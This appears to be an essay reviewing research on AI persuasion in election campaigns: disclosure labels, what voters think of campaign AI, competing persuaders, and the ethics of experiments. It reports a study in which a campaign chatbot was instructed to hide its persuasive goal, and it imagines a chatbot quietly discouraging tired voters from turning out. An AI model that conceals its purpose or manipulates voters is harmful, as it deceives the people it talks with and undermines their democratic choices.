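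Telling people that AI wrote a message barely changes how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Support was only 0.1 points higher with the AI label than with no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0). Only 31 percent of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message, so the label told many readers something new.

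*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels in live conversations with 1,500 UK adults. They all talked with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A prominent AI label | 13.1 |
| The AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

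The instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and an order to hide its persuasive goal. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked with an AI, which may explain why the label alone had no effect.

A defender of AI labels could reply that they are meant to let people decide whether to talk to a machine at all, not to weaken its arguments. Neither experiment measured that decision. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that covert influence is objectionable because it conceals its purpose, and that a label naming only the source doesn't address this. The EU's disclosure rule for chatbots, in force since August 2, 2026, covers only the source.

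The case for disclosing purpose is stronger, but the experiment doesn't show that people judged the arguments better once they knew the chatbot's purpose. They may have dismissed sound arguments along with weak ones. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal may also have put them off, so a campaign whose chatbot had no such instructions might lose less of its persuasive effect. But everyone had been told that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation, and the fuller disclosure still halved the effect, so naming the sponsor in the opening text may not be enough. Disclosure of purpose also depends on the campaign's honesty, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audits.

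### Whether listening makes candidates responsive

Vendors present AI texting as a way for voters to be heard. Aaron Sheeks, who runs the AI platform Akillion, told NPR that its goal is "to put the microphone back in the hand of the voter." Candidates learn very little about what someone wants from a vote, but they could learn from thousands of conversations that, for example, people in one county are worried about a hospital closing. A small campaign could not collect that much information by hand.

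But a campaign can use such information without the candidate changing any position. A candidate who learns that a voter worries about rent can propose a housing policy or just mention rent in the next text. Campaigns already use voters' answers to shape later messages, which is closer to the second. There appears to be no public example of a candidate changing position because of AI conversations. If campaigns published summaries of voters' concerns, anyone could compare them with the candidate's later decisions.

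The effect also depends on whom campaigns contact. If campaigns shift toward mobilization, they will mostly hear from their own supporters, and listening to them could make candidates more responsive to their base and less responsive to everyone else.

### Whether rival systems cancel out

If voters hear both sides, equally persuasive chatbots might leave them better informed even when the effects on the vote margin cancel out, because each side has a reason to correct the other. But a voter who answers one campaign's text may never talk with the other's assistant.

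Even full information doesn't guarantee a better result for most voters. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives a theoretical example in which competition between two politicians reveals all the relevant facts but leaves a majority of voters worse off. In an invented case, two of three equal-sized towns have a hospital. One candidate plans to close one of the hospitals to pay for a small tax cut, and the opponent would keep both open. If nobody knows which hospital would close, both hospital towns vote against the plan because the risk outweighs the tax cut. Once the campaigns reveal which one would close, the town that would keep its hospital votes for the plan, as does the town without one. The plan wins, although both hospital towns would have been better off, on average, if nobody had known.

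Rivalry could also change what campaigns want public opinion to look like. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models political elites who can pay to shift opinion, with AI lowering the price. An elite without a rival prefers an evenly divided public because changing the majority then costs little. When two elites take turns in power, a divided public is also cheap for the rival to win back, so each has a reason to push opinion to where the other can't easily reverse it. Cheaper persuasion can increase or reduce polarization, depending on which incentive is stronger. The model assumes that elites can reliably shift mass opinion, but field experiments with campaigns give little reason to expect this.

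### Discouraging the other side's voters

A campaign improves its margin by one vote whether it turns out one more of its own supporters or keeps one of its opponent's at home. But turnout rises if both sides mobilize equally well and falls if both discourage voters equally well. The margin may be the same in both cases, so a campaign that cares only about winning has no reason to prefer higher turnout.

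The fake Biden call in New Hampshire was a crude attempt to discourage voting. A chatbot could be subtler, perhaps by dwelling on long lines at the polls with someone who already sounds tired. Some discouragement is legitimate, though. If a campaign tells voters something true and relevant about their candidate and some decide to stay home, the campaign has given them a reason and left the decision to them. It does neither if it lies about the election date or secretly targets people who give up easily.

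There is little evidence so far that campaigns can discourage voters on a large scale. The small drop in turnout among Trump leaners in the 2020 trial of online ads could be due to chance. But if a campaign did discourage voters by text, it would be hard to detect, because each conversation is private and the voter file records only that someone didn't vote. An investigator would need the campaign's conversation logs to find out.

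### What the public accepts

Americans don't regard AI as harmless when campaigns use it to contact their own supporters. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024 about 15 ways campaigns use AI. The table gives a selection.

| Use of AI | Worried by it | Sees it as violating norms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive robocalls | 69% | 64% |
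| Automated interactions | 68% | 64% |
| Ad optimization | 64% | 58% |
| Data-driven targeting | 56% | 56% |
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% |

People were about as worried by automated interactions, such as chatbots that talk with volunteers and supporters, as by deceptive robocalls. Attitudes may have changed since 2024, as more people have used chatbots.

Disapproval doesn't seem to hurt parties much. In a separate experiment with 4,451 people, hearing about a party's deceptive use of AI didn't make its supporters, its opponents or independents like it significantly less. But in another experiment, information about deception raised support for a complete stop to AI development and use from 29 to 38 percent. A party that deceives voters with AI may therefore lose little goodwill while making the public more hostile to everyone else who uses AI.

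Later research suggests that people object both to contact from a chatbot and to attempts to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign contacted them about an issue they cared about. They varied whether the contact came from a human or a chatbot and whether it was meant to persuade. People responded less favorably to chatbots and to persuasion. In the 2026 disclosure experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment didn't name the campaign's party, so party loyalty couldn't soften these judgments.

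### The ethics of campaign experiments

Measuring the effects of AI outreach requires experiments on real voters. In *The democratic limits of political experiments*, Beerbohm, Davis and Kern (2020) point out that such experiments influence citizens and their relationships with one another. They classify the specifically democratic concerns this raises but don't try to justify any of them.

An experiment on voters could change who wins. *Making a Difference* (Slough 2024) shows how to calculate the largest effect an experiment could have on the result, which researchers can compare with the expected margin before going ahead. Suppose a trial tests a persuasive chatbot on 3,000 people in a district where 300,000 will vote. If it affects nobody else, it can shift the margin by at most 6,000 votes, or 2 percentage points, even if every participant switches sides. That would be safe where one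 candidate is expected to win by 10 points, but not in a close race. The limit is higher if participants might influence their relatives.

A trial raises this concern less if the campaign already planned to text everyone, because the researchers decide only which version each person gets. The researchers may still help that campaign learn how to win, and its opponents learn the same thing only if the researchers publish the results.
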